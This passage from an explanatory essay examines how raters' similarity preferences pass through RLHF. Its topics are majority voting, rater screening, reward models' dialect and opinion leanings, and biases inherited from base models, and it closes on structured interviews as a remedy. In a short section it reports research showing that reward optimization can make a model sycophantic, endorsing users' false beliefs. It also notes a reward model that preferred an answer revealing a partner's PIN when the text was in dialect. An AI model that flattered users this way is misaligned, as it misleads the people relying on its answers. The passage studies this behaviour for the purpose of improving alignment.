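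One experiment tested the effect of hidden differences on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. It measured how often a reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one when the prompt tried to trick the assistant. The rate was 52% after training on the helpfulness choices, 4% after training on the harmlessness choices, and 25% after training on both, a compromise that neither group of raters had expressed.

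Even a perfect average would not remove similarity bias from an unbalanced pool. In the 70/30 example, the raters prefer style A on average, so the result is correct for the pool but wrong for an evenly split population.

### Majority votes and agreement filters

Some developers collect several votes on each pair and train on the majority's choice. If each of five votes comes from a random member of the 70/30 pool, and p is the 53.9% chance that a vote goes to A, the majority picks A with probability

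10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 57%

The reward gap rises from 0.16 to about 0.30 because a reward model trained on these labels predicts the verdict of a panel of five, which favors A more often than one person does. A panel of 25 would choose A about 65% of the time.

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyses this exaggeration mathematically. In its model, training on the majority vote of m people inflates the fitted scores by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of m. The model assumes that all raters share one underlying standard and differ only by chance, so the inflation applies to real quality as well. With a majority vote of five, a quality gap of 1.5 would grow to about 3.0. Majority voting therefore increases the effects of similarity and quality in the same proportion, relative to the penalty that restrains the policy, and a developer could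 compensate with a stronger penalty. In this analysis, majority labels are also more robust when the statistical model of the raters is wrong.

Discarding pairs on which raters disagree has a similar effect. If three people judge each pair and the developer keeps only the pairs on which all three agree, the log-odds triple, from 0.16 to 0.47, and A wins about 62% of the remaining pairs. HelpSteer3 keeps the three judgments that agree most. If five people made simple either-or choices, this rule would amount to a majority vote, because at least three of them must agree.

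Removing raters who often disagree with the majority can do more damage, since it changes who is in the pool. Suppose a developer screens people with 100 comparisons. In 80 of them the answers differ in quality, and every rater agrees with the majority 80% of the time. In the other 20 the answers differ only in style, and the majority has picked style A each time. Raters who write in style A will match the majority on about 76 of the 100 comparisons on average, and those who write in style B on about 72. If the pass mark is 75, about 64% of style A writers and 28% of style B writers will pass. The share of style A writers then rises from 70% to about 84%, and the reward gap from 0.16 to 0.27, even though raters are never asked about style and both groups judge quality equally well.

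This is a calculation, and a real filter would also remove careless raters, whose random choices weaken the signal about quality. Evidence from other kinds of labelling is consistent with the concern. *Hidden Consensus* cites earlier work in which majority voting under-represented some social groups and passed that imbalance on to trained models. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) suggests that majority labels make hate-speech classifiers overconfident on the posts that people dispute most. The study covers one dataset with three raters per post, so it cannot separate minority values from mistakes. Its extension to reward models is only a hypothesis.

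### Leanings that everyone shares

If every rater writes in style A, nothing offsets the leaning, so A wins 60% of comparisons and the reward gap is the full 0.40. In the mixed pool, a developer who knew each rater's style could notice that one group picks A 60% of the time and the other 40%. The uniform pool has no second group to compare, so the leaning is as hard to detect as it is in one rater's choices.

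Agreement checks can make the uniform pool look better. Two raters from that pool agree on 52% of the style comparisons, compared with 50% in a balanced pool. If the shared leaning were 2.0 instead of 0.4, they would agree on 79%, and a developer might take this as a sign of careful work. Testing the reward model on fresh choices from the same pool would not reveal the leaning either, and InstructGPT's test on held-out raters has the same limitation.

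Many raters may share a taste for familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which raters tended to favour answers to which a base language model assigned higher probability, even among answers matched on correctness. Even a perfectly estimated reward would preserve this taste, so more preference data would not remove it. It may not be similarity bias, since people can enjoy conventional prose that they would not write themselves, but it would also survive pooling if most raters share it.

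### How training enlarges a small gap

A reward gap of 0.16 sounds harmless, but the policy can turn it into a much larger difference in behaviour. The exact solution behind DPO, which Liu and colleagues set out in full, also gives the trained policy's odds of writing y rather than y′:

π(y|x) / π(y′|x) = [π_ref(y|x) / π_ref(y′|x)] · exp( [r(x, y) − r(x, y′)] / β )

Suppose the starting model writes in each style half the time and the penalty strength β is 0.1. The gap of 0.16 multiplies the odds of style A by exp(1.58), or about 4.9, so the policy uses it in about 83% of answers. The same formula gives the last column for the other pools and labels:

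| Raters and labels | Win rate for A | Reward gap | Policy's share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced pool, single votes | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 70% style A, single votes | 54% | 0.16 | 83% |
| 70% style A, majority of five | 57% | 0.30 | 95% |
| 70% style A, unanimous votes of three | 62% | 0.47 | 99% |
| 84% style A after screening, single votes | 57% | 0.27 | 94% |
| 100% style A, single votes | 60% | 0.40 | 98% |

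The weak penalty causes the amplification. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that when β is 1 and the starting model favours neither style, the policy only reproduces the reward model's split, which would be 54% here. With no penalty, even a 51% to 49% preference would make the policy choose the favoured answer every time. InstructGPT's penalty of 0.02 would raise style A's share above 99.9% in this example, though developers can limit the effect by stopping training before the policy reaches the optimum.

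The starting model also matters. If it used style A only 30% of the time, the policy with β = 0.1 would use it 68% of the time instead of 83%. Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty that makes the policy match the reward model's split regardless of the starting model. In their experiments with two small language models, it reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41%. This penalty would prevent the jump to 83%, but the policy would still use style A 54% of the time because that is the reward model's split.

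Shapira and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for sycophancy. Sort a model's possible answers to a prompt into those that endorse the user's false belief and those that correct it. Let p be the share that endorses it before training. Training then changes this share by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the endorsing answers, m₀ is the same average over the correcting ones, and Z is the average over all answers. Endorsement becomes more common exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the starting model gives each kind of answer half the time, and close to zero when it almost always gives the same kind. The proof doesn't depend on the trait being sycophancy, so the same formula applies to style A and gives the rise from 50% to 83%.

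They also trace the gap back to the raters. With a small amount of training, the direction of change depends only on whether endorsing or correcting answers have the higher average reward. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' choices correctly, the kind with the higher average reward is the one favoured by the log-odds of those choices, averaged over all pairs of one endorsing and one correcting answer. Endorsing answers could therefore narrowly win nine pairs out of ten and still have the lower average reward if they lost the tenth overwhelmingly.

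To test the mechanism, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user also stated a wrong belief, and generated 64 answers endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it for each question. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more candidates made sycophantic answers more common on prompts where endorsing answers had the higher average score, and less common on the rest.

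The experiment supports the link from reward to behaviour, but it did not examine the raters behind the reward models. The link from raters to reward rests on the proofs, which assume unlimited data and perfect optimization. Optimization can also reduce an unwanted trait, as it did on most prompts, where the reward favoured correction.

Selecting the best of several answers can amplify even a tiny bias toward one style. If four candidates are equally good and each has a 50% chance of being in the favored style, at least one will be in that style 94% of the time. An answer in that style then wins, however small its advantage, as long as nothing else separates the scores.

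### Whether quality differences swamp the bias

Real differences in quality may overwhelm a leaning of 0.16, since answers are rarely equally good. Pairs of InstructGPT raters agreed on 73% of comparisons, which is what we would expect if each picked the better answer 84% of the time. That corresponds to a quality gap of about 1.65, ten times the style gap in the example. The estimate is rough because it assumes that every pair of answers had the same gap and that the raters agreed because of quality.

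The objection holds when one answer is good and the other is poor. If the style B answer is better by 1.5, the 70/30 pool still picks it 79% of the time. The reward model scores it about 1.3 higher, and a policy trained with a penalty of 0.1 would almost never write the worse answer.

But the policy can write answers beyond the pairs that raters saw, including good answers in either style. Suppose it starts with equal shares of good and poor answers in each style, with quality worth 1.5 and style A worth 0.16. Training practically eliminates the poor answers, whose odds fall by a factor of about 3 million. The good answers still divide 83% to 17% in favour of style A, because they are equal in quality. Quality differences in the data make the style gap harder to estimate, but if they are unrelated to style, they average out over many pairs and do not remove the gap.

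The bias can also outweigh small losses in quality. If style A made an answer worse by 0.1, the pool would still pick it slightly more than half the time, and the policy would use it for about 65% of answers. A loss much larger than 0.16 would reverse the preference. Similarity bias should therefore have the most influence on features that barely affect quality, such as tone, phrasing and spelling.

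All this assumes that the reward model fits a small leaning exactly, but a real one might miss or exaggerate it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a training set that merges several preference datasets. When only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time, almost the same as style A in the example. The researchers also rewrote pairs of answers to differ mainly in jargon. On these pairs, reward models trained on the full set favoured the jargon answer much more often than people did and disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

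Lists, by contrast, won 65.5% of the training comparisons in which only one answer used them. Both the reward models and the people who judged the rewritten pairs strongly preferred lists. Jargon and lists don't measure similarity to a rater, and jargon in the original data may have accompanied real expertise. Still, a reward model can learn a preference of about 54% from data full of larger quality differences, and may rely on it more heavily than the raters did.

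## Whether reward models carry their raters' leanings

A reward model that learns to favor jargon could presumably also learn to favor its raters' dialect or politics. This is hard to show because developers publish little about who judged the answers used to train most reward models. The best evidence comes from researchers who recruited the raters themselves and varied only whose feedback a model learned from. Other studies test finished reward models, whose leanings may have come from sources other than the raters.

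### Learning the habits of particular people

Models can learn to recognise the people who produced their training data. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) showed this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, using language-understanding datasets written by crowdworkers. Models performed better when they also received the writer's ID, and they could identify the most productive writers from the text alone. They often did worse on examples by writers missing from the training data. If one writer tends to put "never" in false statements, for example, a model that recognises that writer's style can guess the answer without understanding the statement.

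Those workers wrote the text themselves, so every example contained clues to its author. Someone who compares two AI answers contributes only a choice, which reveals much less about the rater.

In 2022, OpenAI tested how well InstructGPT's reward models predicted the preferences of raters left out of training. The models were only about 3 percentage points less accurate for these raters than for those they were trained on, but the test could not detect a taste that the whole pool shared. OpenAI may have created such a taste by selecting raters who agreed with its researchers. If that selection favoured people who like cautious, formal English, a reward model that learned to prefer it would have been scored as accurate.

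Even testing on a different pool of raters might reveal little. Suppose a reward model learns from raters who favour style A by 0.4 in log-odds, and the test raters favour style B by the same amount. When two answers differ only in style, the model correctly predicts 60% of the first group's choices and 40% of the second group's. If a tenth of all pairs differ only in style, and the model is equally accurate for both groups on the rest, its overall accuracy is only 2 percentage points lower for the second group. A better test would measure accuracy separately on the pairs where the leaning could matter.

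### Training on one group's feedback

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested the effect of the raters more directly. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender, using a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. An uncensored language model had written the answers, sometimes with instructions to respond as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or someone promoting equality. The answers each participant saw came at random from the same pool of about 1,760, so different groups of participants judged similar material on average.

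The researchers then used DPO to fine-tune seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group's feedback at a time. They used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. DPO trains a model directly on the ratings, without a reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1. Its scores agreed with those of two human experts about 85% of the time on a sample of 50 answers.

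| Feedback compared | Quality scored | Difference between the trained models | Effect of training on everyone's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | +0.083 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | +0.083 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 | −0.242 |

GPT-4o-mini judged about five more answers in every 100 to be emotionally aware when the feedback came from liberal rather than conservative participants, or from White rather than Black participants. These differences are more than half the gain from training on everyone's ratings, although that training used more data. The difference in toxicity is only about a seventh of the reduction from training on everyone's ratings.

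How the researchers combined the ratings affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, while training on the majority verdict for each answer reduced it by 0.158. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. But training on the average rating reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as training on individual ratings, even though averaging also leaves a single verdict per answer. Majority voting may therefore do worse partly because only about three people voted on each answer.

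This is good evidence that the choice of raters can change a model. The researchers started from the same seven base models for each group, so pretraining cannot explain the differences. All three differences are statistically significant, with p-values of 0.010 or less. But the seven models learned from the same people's ratings, so the results show that the differences recur across base models, not that they would recur with new raters. Only 138 participants identified as Black, which limits that comparison to about 690 ratings per group for each quality. The researchers also did not divide the raters at random and train a model on each half, which would have shown how large a difference can arise by chance.

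The experiment provides much weaker evidence about similarity, because a difference between groups can have other causes, such as how strictly each group rates. Women were more likely than men to rate an answer as toxic. Conservative participants had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. (If 40% of White participants called an answer emotionally aware, 44% higher odds would mean about 49% of Black participants did.) In all three comparisons, feedback from the stricter group (women, liberals and White participants) produced the model with the better score. Participants rated answers one at a time, so a generous rater could give 5 to two answers that a stricter rater would give 5 and 4, which hides the difference between them. Asking participants to compare answers directly would avoid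 much of this problem.

The choice of judge also matters, because GPT-4o-mini's ratings of emotional awareness may be closer to those White or liberal participants would give. A Black participant might have found the model trained on Black participants' feedback more emotionally aware, but the researchers did not ask each group to judge the resulting models.

The same data would allow a more direct test of similarity. If conservatives favour answers that resemble their own views, they should rate the answers written as a Republican voter relatively higher than liberals do. The researchers' statistical model adjusts for the instruction behind each answer, but it doesn't estimate whether the instruction affects ratings differently across groups.

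### Dialect in finished reward models

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 public reward models on African American Language, the paper's preferred name for African American English. All had done well on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The researchers used software to rewrite the benchmark's prompts and answers according to rules for the dialect's grammar and pronunciation. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

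All 17 models chose the better answer less often after the text was rewritten in dialect. The drop averaged 4 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 of the models. In the iPhone example, one model scored a refusal highest when the text was in mainstream English, but in the dialect version it gave the higher score to an answer that supplied a PIN.

Every model also scored answers higher in mainstream English than in the rewritten version, and most of the effects were medium or large (Cohen's d from 0.44 to 1.03). The preference persisted when the user's prompt was in the dialect too (d from 0.34 to 0.85), so a match between prompt and answer does not fully explain it. Some speakers of the dialect prefer mainstream English from an assistant, especially for formal writing, so the preference does not necessarily conflict with what users want.

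The rewriting may have caused part of the effect. It turned "person" into "pussen" and "diversity" into "divusity", which a reward model may treat as misspellings. Mire and colleagues also tested text that people had written in the dialect, paired with human translations into mainstream English. Six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language, and two had no significant preference. Much of this text came from social media and it had no prompts, so it was unlike the text that reward models normally score. The evidence for a general preference against the dialect is therefore mixed.

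Tracing the preference to raters is harder still. The researchers used a classifier to estimate how much African American Language was in the models' training data, where that data was public. The average scores were between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for text people had written in the dialect, which suggests that raters saw few answers in the dialect to reject. A model could score the dialect low because it is unfamiliar, or because raters marked down unusual spelling in general, without any rater having favoured their own dialect. GPT-4, rather than people, supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, a dataset that developers used for at least five of the 17 models.

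Results from some of the models suggest that both the base model and the preference data matter. Two models, one built on Mistral and the other on Gemma, were trained on the same preference data. On the rewritten text, their effect sizes in favour of mainstream English were 1.03 and 0.58, respectively. On the human-written text, the Mistral model slightly favoured mainstream English (0.08), while the Gemma model favoured the dialect (0.17). Four models built on Llama 3 8B with different preference data ranged from 0.25 in favour of mainstream English to 0.26 in favour of the dialect. The models in each comparison also differ in size or training method, so neither comparison is controlled.

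### Opinions in finished reward models

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examined whose opinions seven public reward models favour. The main test used 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, with results for 60 demographic groups. Each reward model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages that add up to 100. For a question with N ordered choices, the alignment between a model and a group is

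1 − W / (N − 1)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average number of steps along the scale needed to turn one set of percentages into the other. Suppose a question has four choices, the model puts all its weight on "very good", and everyone in the group picks "somewhat good", the next choice. The distance is 1, and the alignment is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they tended to rank the groups in the same order. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.67. It was as high as 0.91 for rankings of income groups and 0.83 for supporters of different parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups and 0.05 for citizens and non-citizens. The models matched less-educated people from the American South best, and people with more extreme political views were among the worst matched.

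It seems unlikely that less-educated Southerners supplied most of the ratings. The seven models learned from several different datasets, and at least two, Starling and UltraRM, learned from AI feedback. If raters' opinions determined which groups a model matched, we would expect models with different sources of feedback to agree less.

The alignment measure could also produce some of the agreement. A reward model that gives each of two choices 50% will have an alignment of 0.95 with a group that splits 55 to 45, but only 0.70 with a group that splits 80 to 20. Any model with weak preferences will therefore seem closest to groups whose members disagree or answer carelessly. This could help explain why people with extreme views ranked low. Comparing the results with those of a model that always weights every choice equally would show how much of the ranking comes from this effect.

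Elle also tested whether describing the person, for example as born female, would bring the scores closer to the opinions of that person's group. Descriptions did not reliably do this, and most models matched the groups better without one.

### Leanings inherited from the base model

A reward model usually begins as a language model trained on an enormous amount of text before it is trained on any comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that this pretraining can have a lasting effect on the reward model's scores. They ask a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and use the reward model to score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer.

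In earlier work with this method, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama gave them to variations of "Freedom", though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The 2026 paper tested ten leading reward models with 54 versions of the question. Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher than Llama-based models did, and Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher. When the question asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The effect sizes were moderate (0.40 to 0.43).

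The same contrast exists in the base models themselves. To measure it, Christian and colleagues used the mathematical relationship behind DPO, which lets them treat the difference between any two language models as a reward. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it probability q, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is proportional to log(q/p). This ratio can be huge for words that neither model would ever use, so the researchers weighted it by the word's average probability:

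score = ½(p + q) · log(q/p)

If q is 40% and p is 5%, the score is 0.47. A nonsense word whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a much larger ratio but a score of practically zero. In a comparison of two small models, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

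The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. After about 77,000 comparisons, the two models still ranked the words differently. The gap narrowed at first but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. With a second dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000 and found that more data reduced the gap. Roughly 100,000 comparisons seemed necessary to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000.

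Many preference datasets, such as MultiPref, are much smaller than that. A pair of reward models that other researchers trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a large gap. However, their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write, which may preserve its leanings too.

One likely reason for this persistence is that many combinations of feature weights can fit the same rater choices, and training starts from the features the base model has already learned. If few comparisons depend on whether an answer values freedom or love, training on them is unlikely to change the initial ranking much.

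Reward models may also favour answers that resemble those of their own base model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) report in *One Bias After Another* that earlier work on the benchmark RewardBench 2 found that reward models ranked answers from their own base model's family slightly higher on average. In their own tests of five reward models, scores also depended on how closely an answer resembled the writing style of particular language models. A simple correction to the reward model's internal representations worked for some other biases but did not remove this one. This similarity effect is between two models, but it could be mistaken for a human rater's preference for familiar prose.

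*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) recommends building the reward model and the policy from the same lineage, because reinforcement learning worked much less well in its experiments when the two had different starting points. A leaning in the shared base model can then affect training twice, through the policy's starting behaviour and through the reward model's scores. Suppose the starting policy uses style A in 70% of its answers, and the reward model has inherited a score gap of 0.05 in favour of that style. With a penalty strength β of 0.1, training to the optimum raises the share to 79%, even if the raters have no preference between styles.

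Raters may still influence a reward model that inherits leanings from its base model. In the experiment by Christian and colleagues, training on the same comparisons brought the Gemma and Llama reward models closer together. The Gemma model's scores rose for words such as "choice", and the Llama model's rose for words such as "families". One-word answers about the greatest thing ever also differ greatly from the advice and explanations that raters usually compare. But a leaning in a finished reward model is weak evidence about its raters unless researchers can separate it from the base model's leaning.

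### Separating the raters from the base model

A decisive experiment would train two reward models from the same base model on the choices of raters who differ in a known way. Suppose one group writes in style A and the other in style B. Let G_A be the score gap in favour of style A in the model that learns from the first group, and G_B the same gap in the model that learns from the second. As a simple approximation,

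G_A = Q + M + S_A and G_B = Q + M + S_B

Here Q is the real difference in quality, M is the leaning inherited from the base model, and S_A and S_B are what the two groups' similarity preferences add. Q and M cancel in the subtraction, leaving G_A − G_B = S_A − S_B. If each group favours its own style by 0.4 and the reward models learn this exactly, the difference is 0.4 − (−0.4), or 0.8.

Both groups would have to judge the same pairs. Otherwise Q could differ between them, as it could in Kraiger and Ford's comparison of Black and White supervisors. The researchers would also need to know more than each rater's race, gender or party. They would need samples of each rater's writing, or a record of their opinions, from before the comparisons. Training on random halves of the raters would show how much two reward models differ by chance, and repeating the experiment with other base models would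 show whether the result holds beyond one model.

If each group favours its own style by 0.4 in log-odds, about 100 choices per group between equally good answers would be enough to detect the difference in the raters' choices 80% of the time. A leaning of 0.1 would require about 1,600 per group. These figures assume that every choice is independent, so a real study would need more choices and many raters in each group. Training the reward models would take even more data.

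Existing studies and datasets have only some of these features. Ali and colleagues knew who the raters were and used the same base models for each group, but they did not measure similarity. PRISM's participants seldom judged the same pair of answers, and a test using MultiPref would also need samples of the raters' writing or opinions. Planting an artificial bias in a dataset can show that training passes it on, but not that real raters have it.

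The experiment should also measure the leaning in the raters' choices, the reward models' scores and the trained policies' answers. If the two groups choose differently but their reward models score the styles alike, the leaning was lost during reward modelling. If the gap is larger in the scores than in the choices, the reward models amplified it, as happened with jargon.

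## How structured interviews limit similarity effects

Employers who worry that interviewers favour people like themselves have mostly tried to change the interview rather than the interviewer. In an unstructured interview, a manager might talk to one applicant about sailing and the next about spreadsheets, then give each an overall mark. A structured interview has set questions, anchored scoring scales and a fixed rule for combining the scores, so the manager's taste has fewer ways to affect the result. Large studies of structured interviews have found little favouritism by race or gender, but few studies included an unstructured interview for comparison, so it is harder to tell whether the structure is responsible.

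### The components of structure

In 1997, Campion, Palmer and Campion listed 15 components that make an interview more structured. Seven concern what interviewers ask, and eight concern how they score the answers. Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014), in *The Structured Employment Interview*, counted how often each component appeared in descriptions of 104 interviews in research from 1997 to 2010:

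| Part of the interview | Component | Share of interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Base questions on an analysis of the job | 71% |
| Asking | Ask every applicant the same questions | 74% |
| Asking | Limit prompting and follow-up questions | 27% |
| Asking | Use better types of question, such as how the applicant handled a past problem | 78% |
| Asking | Hold longer interviews or ask more questions | 19% |
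| Asking | Control other information, such as test scores or references | 17% |
| Asking | Take no questions from the applicant until the end | 6% |
| Scoring | Rate each answer, or use several scales | 71% |
| Scoring | Use anchored rating scales | 66% |
| Scoring | Take detailed notes | 19% |
| Scoring | Use several interviewers | 45% |
| Scoring | Use the same interviewers for all applicants | 13% |
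| Scoring | Do not discuss applicants between interviews | 4% |
| Scoring | Train the interviewers | 52% |
| Scoring | Combine the scores by formula | 11% |

An anchored scale describes what a weak, average or strong answer looks like, so everyone means roughly the same thing by a 5. Combining scores by formula usually means adding or averaging them instead of letting the interviewer settle on an overall impression.

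The average interview had only about six of the 15 components, although some articles may not have mentioned everything the interviewers did. Two studies of "structured" interviews can therefore be about quite different procedures.

### How structure might weaken first impressions

McCarthy and colleagues explain the expected benefit with theories of individuating information, which is knowledge about a particular person's abilities and behaviour. According to these theories, people first place a stranger in a group, for example by race or gender, and may warm to someone from their own group. They adjust this impression as they learn more, but tend to stop once it seems plausible.

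A structured interview makes it harder for interviewers to stop early, because they have to ask and score every question. Interviewers who must explain their ratings to a colleague also have more reason to be accurate. Scoring scales and notes direct attention to what the applicant said, and in earlier experiments, taking notes reduced the influence of prior expectations. Questions based on the job make the new information more likely to be relevant.

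Suppose an interviewer warms to an applicant from the same town, and this first impression counts as much as one answer. With two answers, the impression makes up a third of the final judgment, and with nine it makes up a tenth. This dilution works only if the answers are informative. McCarthy and colleagues note that group membership can influence judgments at any stage, for example when an answer is ambiguous.

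### Reliability and validity

Interviewers agree more when interviews are structured. A 1995 meta-analysis by Conway, Jako and Goodman covered 111 reliability estimates and found that interrater reliability varied with interviewer training and with how standardized the questions, the scoring of answers and the method of combining ratings were. Asking every applicant the same questions made more difference when interviewers met the applicant separately than when they sat on one panel.

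Interviewers' ratings are also much more consistent with each other when they hear the same answers. *Employment Interview Reliability*, a later meta-analysis of 125 estimates, found an average interrater reliability of 0.74 for panels and 0.44 for separate interviews. People who compare AI answers are more like a panel because they all read the same text, so they already have part of the benefit that structure brings to separate interviews.

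Structured interviews also predict job performance better than unstructured ones. Researchers can compare interview scores with later performance only for the applicants a company hired, so they apply a statistical correction for the missing applicants. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued that earlier corrections had been too large. Their revised correlations are 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Structured interviews ranked first among the selection methods they reviewed, although other researchers dispute some of their choices about when to apply the correction.

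Neither statistic measures similarity bias. As with job ratings, a bias that interviewers share raises their agreement. If the supervisors who later rate the employees share it too, the favouritism will also look like accurate prediction of job performance.

### Similarity effects in structured interviews

Lin, Dobbins and Farh (1992) studied 2,805 Black, White and Hispanic applicants for a custodial job, each interviewed by a racially mixed panel of two. Sharing an interviewer's race had a statistically significant but small effect on ratings. The effect appeared both when interviewers asked about past behaviour and when they asked what applicants would do in hypothetical situations. McCarthy and colleagues point out that the past-behaviour interview had no anchored scales, and that only about 5% of the applicants were White, which made effects involving them hard to detect.

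Sacco and colleagues also studied highly structured interviews, which 708 recruiters conducted one-on-one with 12,203 student applicants, and found no similarity effect. Two older statistical methods, which do not account for ratings coming from the same recruiter, gave different results on the same data.

McCarthy and colleagues set out to use all 15 components. Their data covered 19,931 applicants for professional jobs at a US government agency and 207 interviewers. The agency randomly assigned pairs of interviewers to applicants. Each applicant had three interviews of about 20 minutes, on experience, hypothetical situations and past behaviour. The interviewers scored every dimension on a seven-point scale, and a formula averaged the scores.

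Similarity of race or gender had no significant effect in any of the three interviews. For Black and White applicants, the estimated total similarity effect (w + b in the earlier notation) was between 0.00 and 0.04 points, with a standard error of 0.03. Interviewers' leniency accounted for 2% to 4% of the variance in scores, compared with 22% in the British manufacturer's job ratings. Differences between applicants accounted for 76% to 80%, but this includes any opinion that both members of a panel shared.

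The raw averages are less reassuring, because Black interviewers gave Black applicants about 0.25 points more than White interviewers did (roughly 0.35 standard deviations), while both groups gave White applicants practically the same scores. The statistical model allows for differences between applicants, so it relies heavily on cases in which two interviewers rated the same person. It could therefore miss an effect that both members of a panel shared, for example after discussing the applicant. But a separate analysis of the panels' racial make-up also found no meaningful effect. The raw difference is based on only 273 ratings of Black applicants by Black interviewers in each type of interview, and its cause is unclear.

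The agency held no unstructured interviews for comparison, so the study cannot show that structure removed the similarity effect, even if the true effect is zero. The interviewers were experienced human resources specialists who had two days of training, including in a shared scoring standard. They also discussed any applicant whose total scores differed by more than two points, and could then change their ratings. Their experience, training or discussions might have limited the bias, or they might have shown little bias in any format.

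Structure does not always prevent a similarity effect. Prewett-Livingston and colleagues found a medium effect in police promotion interviews that they described as highly structured, though they did not report every component. None of these large studies measured whether interviewers and applicants shared opinions, personality or ways of speaking. McCarthy and colleagues expected their result to extend to age, education and religion, but left personality and values for future research.

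### Experiments that vary the structure

Experiments that compare people who use a structured procedure with people who do not provide better evidence of cause. In *Tools for fairness*, Wolgast, Bäckström and Björklund (2017) asked 249 Swedish students to choose the best four of 12 applicants for a sales job. Photographs showed that eight applicants were Swedish and four were from the Middle East. Half the students received a tool for working out the job's requirements, rated each applicant against them and saw the average. The rest had only the job description and résumés.

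The students with the tools chose better-qualified applicants. When the Swedish applicants were the best qualified, these students also chose fewer of the Middle Eastern applicants. But when the four Middle Eastern applicants were the best qualified, the tools raised their share of the places by only 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

The researchers then repeated this last condition with 104 new students, warning all of them that careless work would mean starting again. With perfect selection, all the chosen applicants would have been Middle Eastern. This time, the share was 56% with the tools and 46% without them.

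Wolgast and colleagues conclude that motivation strengthens the effect of structure. That is plausible, but everyone in the second experiment received the warning, so the evidence comes from comparing two separate experiments. The difference between gains of 3 and 10 points is small enough to be due to chance. The students were also all Swedish, so the results do not show whether they preferred people like themselves or held a prejudice that students of any background might have shared.

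Scoring may need structure as much as the questions do. Levashina and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Kutcher and Bragger in which structuring only the questions reduced bias against overweight applicants, while structuring both the questions and the scoring eliminated it. Levashina and colleagues also found smaller differences between groups of applicants in studies after 1996 than in earlier ones, which more often had interviewers rate applicants at the end instead of after each question. This comparison covers few studies, and such differences are not similarity effects, but it suggests that the timing of ratings may matter.

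David Quinn's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* (Education Next, 2021) describes an experiment that is closer to the task of judging AI answers. In it, 1,549 American teachers graded a short story supposedly written by a second-grade pupil. The story had two versions, identical except that the pupil's brother was called Dashawn in one and Connor in the other, to suggest a Black or a White author.

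Teachers first judged whether the writing was at grade level, on a scale with no stated criteria. About 35% rated the Connor version at grade level or above, compared with 30% for the Dashawn version. They then rated only how well the writer recounted an event, using a rubric with written criteria for each score. About 37% gave each version one of the top two ratings.

The original gap came mainly from White teachers, who were about 8 percentage points less likely to rate the Dashawn version at grade level. Teachers of colour showed no such gap. This is consistent with White teachers preferring pupils of their own race.

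The rubric always came second, so teachers may have graded more carefully because they were reading the story again. The rubric also had four levels instead of seven. With about 775 teachers per version, the margin of error for each gap is nearly 5 points, so a gap of a few points could have remained under the rubric and gone undetected. The experiment is still some of the best evidence that specific criteria can reduce the influence of an author's identity on judgments of written work.

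### Applying the components to AI answers

Comparing two AI answers already includes several components of a structured interview. Both answers respond to the same prompt, the same rater judges both, and there is no small talk beforehand. Most of the developer's remaining choices therefore concern scoring.

**Fixed criteria.** A developer can set the criteria for a good answer before anyone reads the answers, as employers use a job analysis to set the criteria for an interview. This can greatly increase agreement among raters, as detailed guidelines on hate speech did in a study by Röttger and colleagues.

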